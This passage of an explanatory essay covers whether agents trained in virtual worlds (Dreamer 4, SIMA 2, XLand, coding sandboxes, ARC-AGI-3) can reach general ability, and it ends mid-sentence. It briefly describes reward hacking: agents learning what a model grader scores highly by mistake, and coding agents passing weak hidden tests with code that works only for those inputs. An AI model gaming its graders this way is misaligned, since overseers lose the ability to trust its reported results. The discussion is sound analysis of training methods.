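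Dreamer 4 reached the same goal by a very different route. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, wanted an agent that could learn without touching the game at all, because letting a half-trained robot practice in the real world can be dangerous. They trained it in three stages:

1. The world model learned to predict video of Minecraft, some of it labeled with the player's actions.
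2. The system learned to imitate the recorded players and to predict the rewards for various tasks.
3. The agent practiced inside the world model, starting from moments in the recordings, and learned to improve on what the players had done.

Dreamer 4 then found diamonds in the real game, which took more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions based on the images on the screen. It outperformed VPT, an earlier agent from OpenAI that also learned from recordings, while using a hundredth of the data. Dreamer 4's discount factor was 0.997, so a diamond 20,000 actions away would have had almost no influence on its next action (0.997²⁰⁰⁰⁰ is about 10⁻²⁶). It therefore needed nearer goals, and the human recordings gave it examples of how to reach them.

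Only DreamerV3 supports the strong reading, since Dreamer 4 learned from human play. But Dreamer 4 shows that a learned world model can be accurate enough for an agent to learn useful skills in it. Hafner and colleagues say that broader models such as Genie 3 still have trouble simulating the exact physics of objects, which limits their value for training. Dreamer 4's model simulates these details better, but only for Minecraft.

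Prediction errors can also serve as a reward. *Remember to be Curious* (2026) describes a simulated drone that earned reward whenever it saw something its model of the building had failed to predict. It trained for 110 million steps in 800 scanned buildings, with no other goal. In 100 new scanned buildings, it viewed 74.9 percent of the space in 1,024 steps. The best competing method using color images alone viewed 68.9 percent, and one that also had a depth sensor reached 74.6 percent. The drone could also explore AI-generated scenes without further training.

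The researchers built the drone's model as a three-dimensional reconstruction because generated video did not keep scenes consistent enough. In LingBot-World, one video model they tried, the scene was different after the view turned a full circle. Part of the drone's vision came from DINOv2, a network already trained on images, so the drone did not start entirely from nothing.

### Limits of scale or of the approach

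These agents could take only a few kinds of action. The drone could move forward, turn left, turn right or pause. POET's walker had four motors, and the hide-and-seek agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place. Dreamer 4 had a much wider choice of actions with a mouse and keyboard, but it also had human examples of how to use them.

None of these agents learned a human language. XLand's goals were written in code, and the hide-and-seek agents could not send each other messages. Baker and colleagues note that agents in other experiments have developed forms of communication, but these fall far short of conversation. Researchers who did use language found it difficult. In Quanta Magazine's *By Exploring Virtual Worlds, AI Learns in New Ways*, researchers reported that agents in virtual homes could reach given coordinates 94 percent of the time without GPS, but followed complex verbal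 directions only 30 to 40 percent of the time. Those figures date from 2022, before developers routinely built agents on large language models.

The agents' skills also did not extend far beyond the worlds they had trained in. Bauer and colleagues had some reason to think that greater scale would help, because AdA's scores rose steadily as they enlarged its network from 6 million to 265 million parameters, gave it a longer memory and increased the pool of tasks from 200 million to 25 billion. They suggested that larger models of this kind might become a general starting point for learning tasks in the real world. Baker and colleagues thought that competition in a sufficiently complex world could lead to open-ended growth.

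But the AdA team measured these gains on tasks generated in the same way as the training tasks. They also found that a larger network helped less when the training worlds were too simple, and that human demonstrations could not make up for what XLand lacked. More computing would probably have produced a better XLand player, but there is no sign that this player could have done things XLand doesn't contain.

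Both Clune and Wang et al. see this as a limit of the approach, at least when the world is fixed. Clune wrote that no amount of self-play in Go or virtual soccer will produce an agent that can drive or write poetry. He is surely right about narrow worlds, but his objection leaves open whether an agent could learn from nothing in a world that keeps producing new kinds of problems.

Nobody has yet built such a world. Clune suggested using a neural network to generate the environments, since in principle it could produce any environment. In his team's first experiments, a generator network produced data that was used to train another network to recognize handwritten digits. He said he did not know what reward would lead a generator to keep producing useful worlds. The Genie models can now generate a far wider range of scenes, but they were trained on recorded data, so an agent trained inside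 them would still depend indirectly on that data.

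## Agents that start from human data and then train in virtual worlds

Most developers now train a model on human data first and then let it practice in a virtual world, which is the order the weak reading describes. This has produced far more capable agents than training without human data, but it is hard to tell how much the virtual world contributed.

### Why human text came first

Silver and Sutton divide the recent history of AI into an era of simulation, an era of human data and an era of experience that is just beginning. In the era of simulation, agents matched or beat people at backgammon, poker, Stratego and the racing game Gran Turismo, all of which have a simulator and a clear reward. But these agents did not go on to solve open-ended problems, where it is hard to say exactly what should earn a reward. Language models could do a much wider range of tasks because people had written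 about nearly all of them. Most researchers therefore switched to human data.

Human data also helps an agent get started, because an agent can learn from reward only after it has earned some. Suppose a program can be repaired only with one particular string of 100 characters from an alphabet of 100. A network choosing characters at random would find it once in 10²⁰⁰ attempts. A language model trained on millions of programs might find it once in 20, which gives it a 56 percent chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. Designers can help an agent that lacks human data by rewarding smaller steps, such as each item DreamerV3 obtained on the way to a diamond, but they have to know what the steps are.

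*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes how builders of agents for three-dimensional worlds stopped training them from scratch, in stages, because agents trained that way did badly outside their training worlds. The builders first used vision networks pretrained on images, then added pretrained representations of words and sentences, and finally used entire models trained on much of the internet.

### From SIMA 1 to SIMA 2

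Google DeepMind (2024) announced the first SIMA agent as a shift from mastering single games to following instructions in many. According to *One Agent, Many Environments*, SIMA 1 learned by imitating people in seven commercial video games and four research environments. The team divided recordings of these people playing into 10-second tasks, each with a text instruction. Google DeepMind's *SIMA 2* (2025) reports that SIMA 1 learned more than 600 skills this way, such as climbing a ladder or opening a map. It had pretrained vision but learned language from scratch, so it understood only the words in its training instructions.

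DeepMind announced SIMA 2 in November 2025 and described it in detail that December. It is a Gemini model trained to play video games. The team chose Flash-Lite, a less capable version of Gemini, because the agent has to make decisions quickly. Like a human player, the agent sees the screen but not the game's hidden state, and it acts with a keyboard and mouse. It can also talk to the user and write out its reasoning before it acts.

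The team trained it in seven commercial games and three research environments, using three kinds of material:

1. Recordings of human play made up most of the data. Some players described their actions afterward. Others worked in pairs, with one person giving instructions and the other carrying them out. The model learned to reproduce their key presses and mouse movements, and the team mixed in ordinary Gemini training data so that it would not forget what it already knew.
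2. Recordings do not contain the players' thoughts. For a small set of good examples, the larger model Gemini Pro wrote reasoning and dialogue that fitted the events on the screen, and SIMA 2 learned to produce these along with its actions.
3. In a final stage of reinforcement learning, the agent attempted tasks for itself. Each task had a saved game, an instruction and a program that checked the result. People suggested most of the tasks, and the team removed any that a person couldn't finish in time.

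SIMA 2 completed 65 percent of the test tasks in its training games, compared with 31 percent for SIMA 1 and 71 percent for people, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). The people already knew the games, but time limits as short as three seconds lowered their scores. SIMA 2 came close to them at using machines and moving objects but was further behind at gathering resources and fighting. To hunt a deer in the game Valheim, for example, a player must creep up from downwind, strike quickly and give chase if the deer bolts.

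Julian Togelius, who studies AI and games at New York University, called the result interesting in NYU's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*. He said earlier attempts to train one system on many games had not succeeded, and described playing in real time from images alone as "hard mode".

SIMA 2 differs from SIMA 1 in its base model, its data and an extra stage of training, so its lead doesn't show which change mattered. A comparison with ordinary Gemini is more useful. Without training on gameplay, Flash-Lite completed 3.2 percent of the automatically scored tasks in the training environments and the larger Gemini Pro completed 7.0 percent, even though the SIMA Team worked hard on their prompts. These models had learned very little about acting in a three-dimensional world from pretraining on text and images. This is some support for the weak reading,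 but most of what the team added was recorded human play, so better recordings may have mattered more than practice.

The training also cost SIMA 2 some of its ability to reason. The team compared its scores on three standard tests with those of the original model:

| Test | Change after learning from recordings | Change after reinforcement learning as well |
|---|---|---|
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | −4.0% | −8.4% |
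| Mathematics (AIME) | −25.5% | −15.4% |
| Science (GPQA Diamond) | −16.3% | −19.5% |

The SIMA Team called these losses modest. That is fair for programming, but the science score fell by almost a fifth, which is a large drop for an agent that is meant to become more general.

### Games that SIMA 2 had never played

The team kept two games out of training. ASKA, in which the player builds a Viking village, had been on sale only since June 2024, so it was new to Gemini as well as to SIMA 2. Minecraft was not new to Gemini, because the internet is full of material about it. SIMA 2 beat SIMA 1 by more than 10 points in both games. Of 50 kinds of Minecraft task, SIMA 1 could complete only two, collecting dirt and fighting spiders, while SIMA 2 succeeded at least some of the time at 26.

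SIMA 1 had seen campfires in its training games but struggled to find one in ASKA, where they looked different. SIMA 2 noticed something in the distance, said it might be a campfire and walked over to check. It could also follow instructions in French, German and Mandarin, although all its gameplay data was in English, and it took an ax emoji and a tree emoji as a request to chop down a tree. Those abilities came from pretraining.

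The team also tested people who played video games but had never tried these two. On their first attempts, these players completed about 32 percent of a sample of ASKA tasks and 19 percent of a sample of Minecraft tasks. The team concluded that SIMA 2 was approaching the level of a person playing the games for the first time. But after two or three tasks, people had learned how the game worked and where things were, so the team could no longer count them as beginners. SIMA 2 has a short memory and needed more training to make lasting progress.

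### Practice without human demonstrations

To provide that training, the team built a loop from three models. Gemini sets a task that seems achievable from the current state of the game, and SIMA 2 attempts it. A second copy of Gemini scores a video of the attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 counting as success. SIMA 2 then trains on the scored attempts and starts again. The task setter can also identify weak skills and assign more practice on them, as it did with ASKA's unusual crafting menu.

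In the first experiment, the team fixed the list of ASKA tasks in advance. SIMA 2 at first succeeded at fewer than a quarter of them. After several rounds of training, it passed the threshold on every task, and its average score was higher than that of people who had played ASKA for hours. These scores are weaker evidence of skill than they appear, because the same model graded the agent during training and in the final test. An agent trained this way may learn to do whatever the grader scores highly, including things it scores highly by mistake.

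A second experiment gave better evidence because the game itself determined whether the agent had succeeded. The team let Gemini choose the practice tasks, then had a person guide the trained agent through the early stages of a new game. The agent got much further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour.

The team then moved the loop into worlds generated by Genie 3. SIMA 2 practiced in city scenes, with tasks such as finding a lollipop in a candy store, and improved by 25 points or more on many of them. It also improved on most of the test tasks in natural landscapes, where it had not practiced, such as walking to a red mushroom. Jeff Clune, a member of the team, had suggested in 2019 that a neural network could generate an agent's environments. The tasks in this first success with the idea mostly tested navigation, and Gemini again graded the attempts.

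### Training in software workplaces

The most commercially important virtual worlds contain no landscapes at all. In a software workplace, as in SIMA 2's final stage of training, developers need a starting state, an instruction and a way to check the result. A typical coding exercise has these parts:

1. **The task.** Engineers take a real repository, restore the version from just before a programmer fixed a bug, and write a request to fix it.
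2. **The sandbox.** They put the files on an isolated computer, where the agent can read and edit them and run commands. Every attempt starts from a fresh copy, so nothing the agent breaks stays broken.
3. **The grader.** When the agent finishes, a program runs tests that the agent has not seen. It gives a reward of 1 if the code passes them all and 0 otherwise.

One common training method compares several attempts at the same task. If 4 out of 16 attempts pass, the average reward is 0.25. Each success is 0.75 above the average and each failure is 0.25 below it, so the algorithm makes the choices in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failures less likely. If all 16 fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing. The tasks therefore have to match the model's current ability, as they did in XLand. A model with no pretraining would learn very little because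 it would almost never pass a task.

The grader is the weak point. If the hidden tests check a function on just three inputs, an agent can earn full reward by writing code that works only for those three. Formal mathematics has much better graders, because a proof checker examines every step.

Leading laboratories had adopted this kind of training by early 2025. Silver and Sutton reported that coding models increasingly learned by running their code and seeing what happened. They also quoted the Chinese company DeepSeek, which found that a model given the right incentives developed advanced strategies without being taught how to solve problems. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had prototype agents that used a computer through the same interface as people. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model of that name, released in September 2026, draws on work in pretraining, reinforcement learning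 and alignment and leads in software engineering and computer use.

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives two conditions for automating a field with models that reason before answering. The base model must contain enough knowledge of the field, and the field must provide exact feedback on whether an answer is correct. Programming meets both, which helps explain why coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex succeeded early. The foundation notes that building the environments and graders is expensive even for programming, and it expects developers to extend the method first to fields where the investment will pay off.

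Laboratories therefore already train some of their best models in the order the weak reading describes, though this doesn't show that the models needed the practice.

### Games without instructions

Training in many games or repositories might teach a model only how to handle similar ones. In March 2026, François Chollet and Mike Knoop's ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3 to test whether AI could learn something new. It consists of 135 small games, 110 of them private. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of colored cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell, but isn't told the rules or the goal. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols, so knowledge from human text should help very little.

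Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only the games that at least two of them finished. When the foundation says that people can solve every game, it means that some people can solve each one, so solving them all is a higher standard than matching the average person.

A player's score on a level depends on how many actions it took:

level score = (h / a)²

Here h is the number of actions a typical successful person took and a is the number the AI took. If a person takes 10 actions and the AI takes 100, the AI scores 1 percent. Later levels count for more, so a model that finished only the first of five levels in every game, in as many actions as a person, would score 6.7 percent overall. The best model at launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 percent, so it was struggling even with levels designed as tutorials.

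Before the full launch, the best AI system was StochasticGoose, an image-processing network trained by reinforcement learning. It scored 12.58 percent on an earlier selection of games, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). That result made learning by trial and error look like the more promising approach.

Language models then improved quickly. In July 2026, Alberto wrote in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that OpenAI's best score on the test had risen from 0.43 to 7.8 percent in three months. He
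predicted that models would saturate the test by the end of the year if the trend continued, but they did so in less than two months.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard setup | Setup adapted to OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI measured the 38.3 percent itself, and The Decoder reported it in *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. By November, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 had scored 100 percent, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 99.09 percent and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 97.72 percent. That list does not show which setup produced each score.

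The two setups differ in what the model retains. In the standard one, GPT-6 Astra keeps only the notes it selects to carry forward. In the adapted one, it also keeps its hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and software condenses the record when it gets long. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7 percent in the adapted setup with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points higher than in the standard setup at maximum effort. Chollet accepts general-purpose settings that any customer can use, but not software custom-made for the test. Accepting a setting that keeps the model's reasoning between moves seems reasonable, since people also remember why they made their last move.

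With its memory intact, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. It worked out the rules of each game and recorded them in a shorthand it invented. Like DeepMind's AdA, it used its memory to learn the new worlds, without further training. But AdA had trained only in XLand, while Astra had started from human data and was playing games designed to be unlike any others.

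How Astra acquired this ability is less clear. ARC Prize believes that developers' models had trained, by accident or design, on many puzzles resembling its first two tests. Gemini 3, for example, used the tests' numerical color code in its reasoning although nobody had told it the code. Developers could also generate thousands of games like those in ARC-AGI-3, although the private games are deliberately different from the public ones. If they did, the high scores would be weaker evidence of general learning but stronger evidence of how well models can learn from practice in virtual worlds.

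Part of the original difficulty may have been visual. *DiG-bench* (2026) reports that when researchers converted five of the public games to text, Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level. It had scored 0.4 percent on the ARC Prize Foundation's test at launch. The text versions were not exact copies, and the public games are easier than the private ones. The foundation had concluded otherwise, because Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 percent on one game with the same images when researchers gave it a handcrafted strategy. Both results suggest that early 2026 models had more of the necessary ability than their scores indicated.

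ARC Prize does not regard Astra as human-level AI. ARC Prize's games have fixed rules and definite goals, so they leave out much of what makes the real world difficult.

### What does the teaching

Silver and Sutton expect experience to become the main source of improvement and eventually to dwarf human data. They argue that the most useful human data is running out, and that human data can't contain discoveries nobody has made. They imagine an agent trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago, which might explain a physical event by spirits, and one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago, which would use Newton's laws. Either agent would have to test ideas against the world to get beyond the reasoning it was trained on.

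Their best example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that writes formal proofs. It began with about 100,000 proofs by human mathematicians, then produced 100 million more, a thousand times as many, from its own experience interacting with a proof checker. It became the first program to win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, ahead of systems that relied more on human data.

The rival view is that practice mainly refines what a model learned in pretraining. The ARC Prize Foundation leaned toward this view in spring 2026, when it wrote that models' ability to reason, unlike humans', is tied to their knowledge of a field. SIMA 2's grasp of Mandarin and emojis fits this view, because the agent applied knowledge from pretraining to actions it had learned in English. So does its success in Minecraft, a game that Gemini's pretraining data covered at length. But Astra's results on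 the ARC-AGI-3 games count against a strong version of the view, because players can use so little prior knowledge in those games.

Other experiments support learning from experience. SIMA 2 learned to put out campfires and use the crafting menu in the game ASKA without any human demonstrations of it. In March 2026, models with only pretraining still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles from 2019, while the best reasoning models now score 98.5 percent. The ARC Prize Foundation credits the first breakthrough on these puzzles to reasoning during the test, so practice doesn't explain all of the improvement.

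The two views are closer than they appear, because sharpening can produce abilities that look new. Suppose that building a shelter takes five steps, and a pretrained model gets each one right 10 percent of the time. It will build a shelter once in 100,000 attempts, or practically never. If practice on the separate steps raises each to 80 percent, the model will succeed about one time in three. Building a shelter will then look like a new ability, even though the model could already do each step some of the time. Practice cannot easily teach a step the model never takes even by accident, and human examples remain the quickest source for those steps.

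Human data also affects how agents are graded. The Gemini models that set SIMA 2's tasks and judged its attempts had learned from human records what a campfire is and what it means to put one out. In a software workplace, people wrote the repositories and usually the tests. An agent could get nearly all its training from its own experience, as AlphaProof did, and still depend on people to define success.

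## What an agent formed in a virtual world would know and lack

An agent in a virtual world learns what helps it earn reward there, no matter who decides what is rewarded. We can predict what such an agent would know by asking what conditions would make a piece of knowledge useful in its world, then checking whether agents trained under those conditions acquired it.

### Six abilities

Object permanence is useful to an agent when things it can't see still affect its reward. This was true for OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents, which trained for hundreds of millions of games in which opponents kept passing behind walls. In one follow-up task that tested object permanence, the agent was fixed in place, watched boxes disappear to the left or right, and had to report how many had gone each way. The hide-and-seek training gave it no clear advantage, perhaps because it had needed to remember where opponents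 were but never to count them.

An agent that moves things around needs some everyday physics to predict where they will go. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained world models on five simulated tasks, including pushing a T-shaped block, and a planner used each model's predictions to choose actions. The planner succeeded in 90 percent of block-pushing attempts with the best models and 26 percent with the worst. The models differed only in the ready-made vision network that processed their images, which means that much of the skill depended on training outside the simulation. Such a model also learns the simulator's version of physics, including bugs like the one that let seekers ride on boxes in OpenAI's hide-and-seek game.

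A map of space helps an agent when it has to start from new places or find a way around a closed door. In *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*, Banino, Barry and colleagues (2018) tested whether their agent had such a map by opening doors in a maze to create shortcuts. The agent took the shortcuts as soon as they became available, but the agents they compared it with did not reliably do so. In mazes with several rooms, their agent also reached its goals more often than an expert human player.

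Tools are useful when the agent cannot reach a reward with its body alone. DeepMind's first XLand agent once improvised a ramp, but its successor, AdA, could not use one object to move another, which it had rarely needed to do.

An agent benefits from modeling other agents when their next move affects its reward. The hiders in hide-and-seek locked up the ramps in advance, which could reflect foresight or just a routine they had learned because it worked in earlier games. Pairing an agent with an unfamiliar kind of companion is a more revealing test. The XLand agent at first failed a test of this kind, in which it had to lead a player that followed it around.

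An agent that has to act on instructions learns to connect words to things. SIMA 1 had trouble with the campfires in a new game, which suggests that it had connected the word "campfire" to a particular look.

### What a capable agent must contain

Each of these tests samples one ability in one agent. A theorem gives a more general answer for one kind of knowledge, which is how the world changes when the agent acts. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of long goals must contain a model of its environment. They also showed how an outsider could recover this model from the agent's choices, without looking inside it. They assumed the following:

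- The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, its rules never change, and it is possible to get from any state to any other.
- The agent sees the whole state. Given the same goal and the same history, it always chooses the same action.
- For every goal with up to n subgoals, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. Here δ (delta) is a failure rate between 0 and 1.

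A goal can be a sequence of subgoals or a choice between sequences. A maintenance robot, for example, might have to either repair a machine in several steps or find an engineer. Let P be the true probability that an action in one state leads to some other state. The recovered estimate of P is then wrong by at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

If P is 0.6 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 7 percentage points for an agent that can handle goals with 101 subgoals, and 0.7 points for one that can handle 10,001. An agent that can carry out longer plans must therefore contain a more accurate model.

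The recovery method offers the agent a series of choices. Suppose that each cast of a net into a simulated river catches a fish with probability 0.6, and that an outsider wants to learn this number from the agent. The outsider gives it a goal it can meet in either of two ways. It can raise its left hand, then cast ten times and catch at most k fish, or raise its right hand, then cast ten times and catch more than k. Because the agent has to commit itself with its first action, a good agent will raise the hand that goes with the likelier result:

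| k | Chance of at most k fish | Chance of more than k | Better hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 17% | 83% | Right |
| 5 | 37% | 63% | Right |
| 6 | 62% | 38% | Left |
| 7 | 83% | 17% | Left |

The best possible agent switches hands between 5 and 6 only if the chance of a catch is between about 0.55 and 0.65. With 100 casts instead of ten, the switch would narrow that range to about one percentage point. An agent with a δ of 0.2 would have to switch at the same place, because using the wrong hand would cut its chance of success to at most 62 percent of the best possible. The outsider's estimate would be only a little less precise.

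The argument doesn't work for an agent that has only immediate goals. If its goal is to catch a fish on the next cast, a good agent will cast whether the chance is 1 in 10 or 9 in 10, so we can't infer the chance from its choice. Richens and colleagues proved that no procedure can recover the probabilities from such an agent.

They also tried a version of the method on agents that broke the third assumption. In a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, every agent failed completely at some goals. The average error in the recovered model was still low, and it fell as the agents learned to achieve longer goals. In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) extended the theorem to environments that the agent only partly sees and to agents that choose partly at random, provided that δ is below one half. Choosing partly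 at random therefore does not let an agent avoid learning about its world.

The theorem holds for any architecture, so a non-human-like design would need this knowledge as much as a brain does. But the proof establishes less than the word "model" may suggest. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term is ambiguous and that even a rule for choosing actions can count as implicitly containing a model. Richens and colleagues accept that their proof does not show that an agent plans with its model. The agent may also know very little about rare events, because when P is small, the error can be large relative to it.

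They suggest that their result might explain how abilities such as social cognition could develop without a complex social life. This seems too strong, because even a perfect model of a river with no other people contains nothing about what other people believe. The model also describes the simulated world, where the agent is competent, rather than ours. If real rivers yield a fish on 20 percent of casts and the simulated river has a different rate, an agent that knows only the simulation will have the wrong rate for real rivers.

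Variety in the training worlds should help. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that an agent that can cope with a large set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate model of what causes what. Richens and colleagues later showed that coping with such changes takes more knowledge than achieving many goals in an unchanging environment.

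### Whether the inside comes to resemble a brain

Two agents could contain the same probabilities but store them in completely different ways, so training could give an agent the same probabilities as a human brain without making its internal workings similar. If training also makes the workings similar, engineers might end up with a rather human-like mind without having copied one.

The best-known evidence that it does comes from grid cells. These neurons become active when an animal is at any of a set of places arranged in a hexagonal pattern, and they help the animal keep track of its position from its own movements. Before building their maze agent, Banino and colleagues trained a network to track its position in a simulated square arena. The network received its speed and direction, and after 15 seconds of movement its estimate was off by 16 centimeters on average. Of the 512 units in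 one layer, 129 developed grid-like patterns. These patterns appeared only when the researchers made the task harder for the network, for example by silencing half of that layer's units at random at each step.

*No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete, 2022) reported training more than 11,000 networks on similar tasks. Most learned to track their position, but few developed grid-like units. Whether they did depended largely on how the position was encoded in the network's output. Networks that output plain coordinates did not develop grids, but some trained to output a special set of target patterns did. Schaeffer and colleagues argued that researchers had chosen those targets because they already knew what grid cells looked like. There are also concerns that the patterns in Banino's network were no more grid-like than smoothed random noise.

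Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, are more positive about the approach overall. They conclude that networks reliably learn grid cells when they have to track position, represent it well and obey some biological limits, such as low firing rates. But standard networks seem to track position with other units, whose activity forms stripes, and can do so without their grid cells. In the leading account of the brain, grid cells are essential for tracking position. So networks may produce the same patterns as the brain through a different mechanism.

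Huh and colleagues proposed a much broader hypothesis in 2024, the Platonic representation hypothesis. It holds that as networks grow, their internal representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever kind of data they learned from. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) argues that if brains share this model, whatever makes networks' representations more alike should also make them more similar to the brain's.

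Huh and colleagues' evidence included a test on 1,024 captioned pictures. For each one, a vision network finds the ten most similar pictures and a language model finds the ten most similar captions, and the score is the overlap between the two lists. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the test with far more pictures. On average, the two lists shared 1.35 of their ten items in the original collection, but only 0.08 in a collection of 15 million. For a picture of a car, both networks may pick the only other car in a small collection, but in a large one the vision network finds a car in the same pose while the language model finds a caption about the same make. Koepke and colleagues concluded that the networks share broad categories but organize the details differently.

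Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger networks can score as more similar even when their representations are unrelated. After correcting for this, they saw little sign of overall convergence, although there was still significant overlap in which items the networks represented as close neighbors. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) examines whether the dispute comes from different criteria of similarity. That may explain the differing results, but a network would have to share more than broad categories with a brain to resemble it closely.

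Li and colleagues tested the hypothesis on models of simulated worlds. Models that used three families of transformer-based vision network grew more alike as they learned to predict the same world. For several pairs, the researchers could splice layers of one model into the other, with a small adapter between them, and the combined model still planned well. A model that used an older, convolutional vision network did not converge with the rest. It was also usually the worst planner, which may partly explain why. Still, if learning about the same world did not make two kinds of artificial network alike, there is little reason to expect it to make either resemble a brain.

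Direct comparisons with the brain are also discouraging. As networks got better at recognizing objects, they at first also got better at predicting how neurons in a monkey's visual cortex would respond to a picture. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, found that this trend reversed once networks passed about 70 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition. A network from 2023 with superhuman accuracy predicted the neurons' responses no better than one from 2019. The more accurate networks had come to rely on clues that matter less to people, such as backgrounds and watermarks. When researchers trained networks to use the parts of a picture that people find important, the match with the brain improved.

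This is strong evidence that better performance alone doesn't make a network more like a brain. It is weaker evidence about virtual worlds, because these networks learned to label pictures and never had to act, and watermarks would be little help to an agent that had to pick things up.

Go programs learn by acting in a simulated world, and they can fail in ways that people would not. In 2023 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues reported training a program to exploit weaknesses in KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human. Their program won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo, though it was not good at Go in general. It got KataGo to form a ring of stones, then gradually surrounded the ring. KataGo responded too late, although a competent human player would have seen the danger. People could learn the trick and beat KataGo with it. KataGo had learned mainly by playing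 against itself and had presumably rarely faced an opponent that played this way.

### What the simulation leaves out

In *Virtually Impossible*, Kugele, Neemeh and colleagues argue that simulated people are poor substitutes for real ones in psychological research. Researchers would have to simulate every aspect of the real world or show that whatever they left out does not matter. Human-level AI doesn't need to resemble us as closely, since the test is what it can do. But the omissions the paper describes could also limit what an agent can do.

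Virtual worlds leave out most bodily sensation. They consist almost entirely of things to look at, whereas human skin alone has four kinds of receptor for pressure and stretching, and people also feel heat, pain and the position of their limbs. Builders can give an agent a hunger level and reward it for eating. That might teach it to look for food, but would teach it little about nausea, which a nurse needs to understand.

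Culture is harder to add. In Kugele and colleagues' example, a judge relies on laws, precedents, and the work of jurors and lawyers, so the verdict is not the work of one brain. An agent raised in simulation might rediscover arithmetic, because any world with objects has things to count. But however intelligent it was, it could not work out the French word for bread or the speed limit in Ohio, because those depend on what people happened to adopt. A group of learners like the one David Silver's company plans might well invent a language, but it would not be English.

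The same problem arises with facts about nature. If nobody programs rust into the world, iron will last forever there, and the agent will have no reason to suspect that iron can decay.

An agent with these gaps could still be intelligent. A person from an isolated community might know as little about Ohio and could soon learn. But an average adult already knows such things about the society they live in, so an agent trained only in a simulation would fail many ordinary tasks until it had studied our society. The strong reading holds only if this later study is a small part of the agent's education.

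### A world without brains

Agents whose minds run outside the simulated physics would also not know what produces their thoughts, since they would find no brain in their bodies. They would have good evidence for the dualism that Chalmers expected them to adopt, in which something outside the physical world controls their bodies. A blow to the head might damage an agent's skull without affecting its thoughts. When an agent decided to raise its arm, the arm would move, but scientists in that world would find no earlier physical event that explained the movement.

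If these agents concluded that a mind cannot be a physical mechanism, they would be wrong, because their own minds run on computers in our world. They would also be badly prepared for human medicine, since nothing in their experience would lead them to expect that a stroke can take away speech or that an injection can stop a person from thinking. Builders who anticipated this error could avoid it by making thought depend on an organ in the simulated body.

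### With and without human text

An agent pretrained on human text would have read about brains, strokes and simulations before entering the virtual world. The table compares such an agent with one raised only in simulation.

| Subject | Raised only in simulation | Pretrained on human text, then trained in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Language | None, or one that the agents invented | Human languages from the start |
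| History, law and customs | Only those of its own world | Broad knowledge of ours, from reading |
| Everyday physics | The simulator's rules | The simulator's rules, plus written accounts of ours |
| Bodily feelings | Whatever the builders included | The same, plus human descriptions |
| Its own mind | What it can infer from inside, perhaps dualism | Human theories about brains and computers |

The usual objection to pretrained models is that they know words only through other words. The Transmitter's *‘Digital humans’ in a virtual world* makes this objection and describes how the company Altera tried to overcome it by connecting ChatGPT to each of 1,000 agents in Minecraft. The article argues that when one agent asks another for a pickaxe, both know what the word refers to in their world, but it reports no test of this. Even if they do know, the word refers to a Minecraft pickaxe, and using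 one doesn't make anyone's arms ache. Training in the virtual world connects words to objects, but only as the simulator represents them.

Reading can also mislead the agent, since much of what people have written about the real world will be false in a simplified one. But the pretrained agent can use this mismatch to discover what its world leaves out, while an agent raised only in simulation has no other world to compare with its own. For example, the pretrained agent has read that iron rusts, so it can notice that the iron around it does not.

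## Whether skill learned in simulation carries over to the real world

An agent trained in a virtual world where iron never rusts will be wrong about how real iron behaves. The fourth premise is that such mistakes are manageable, so what an agent learns in a virtual world carries over to the tasks people do. Roboticists use the term "reality gap" for the performance an agent loses when it moves from simulation to the real world. If a robot arm stacks 95 cups out of 100 in the simulator but only 60 in the laboratory, the gap is 35 percentage points.

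### How a small error grows

The gap between performance in simulation and in the real world depends on how far the simulator's rules differ from reality's and on how long the task lasts. The computer scientists Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh made this precise in 2002 with a result known as the simulation lemma.

Let d be the largest disagreement between simulator and reality about the probability of anything that might happen next, given the same state and action. If a cast of the net catches a fish 60 percent of the time in the simulated river and 20 percent of the time in a real one, d is at least 0.4. Let e be the largest error in the reward. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor γ, a common form of the lemma puts the difference between an agent's expected return in the two worlds at no more than

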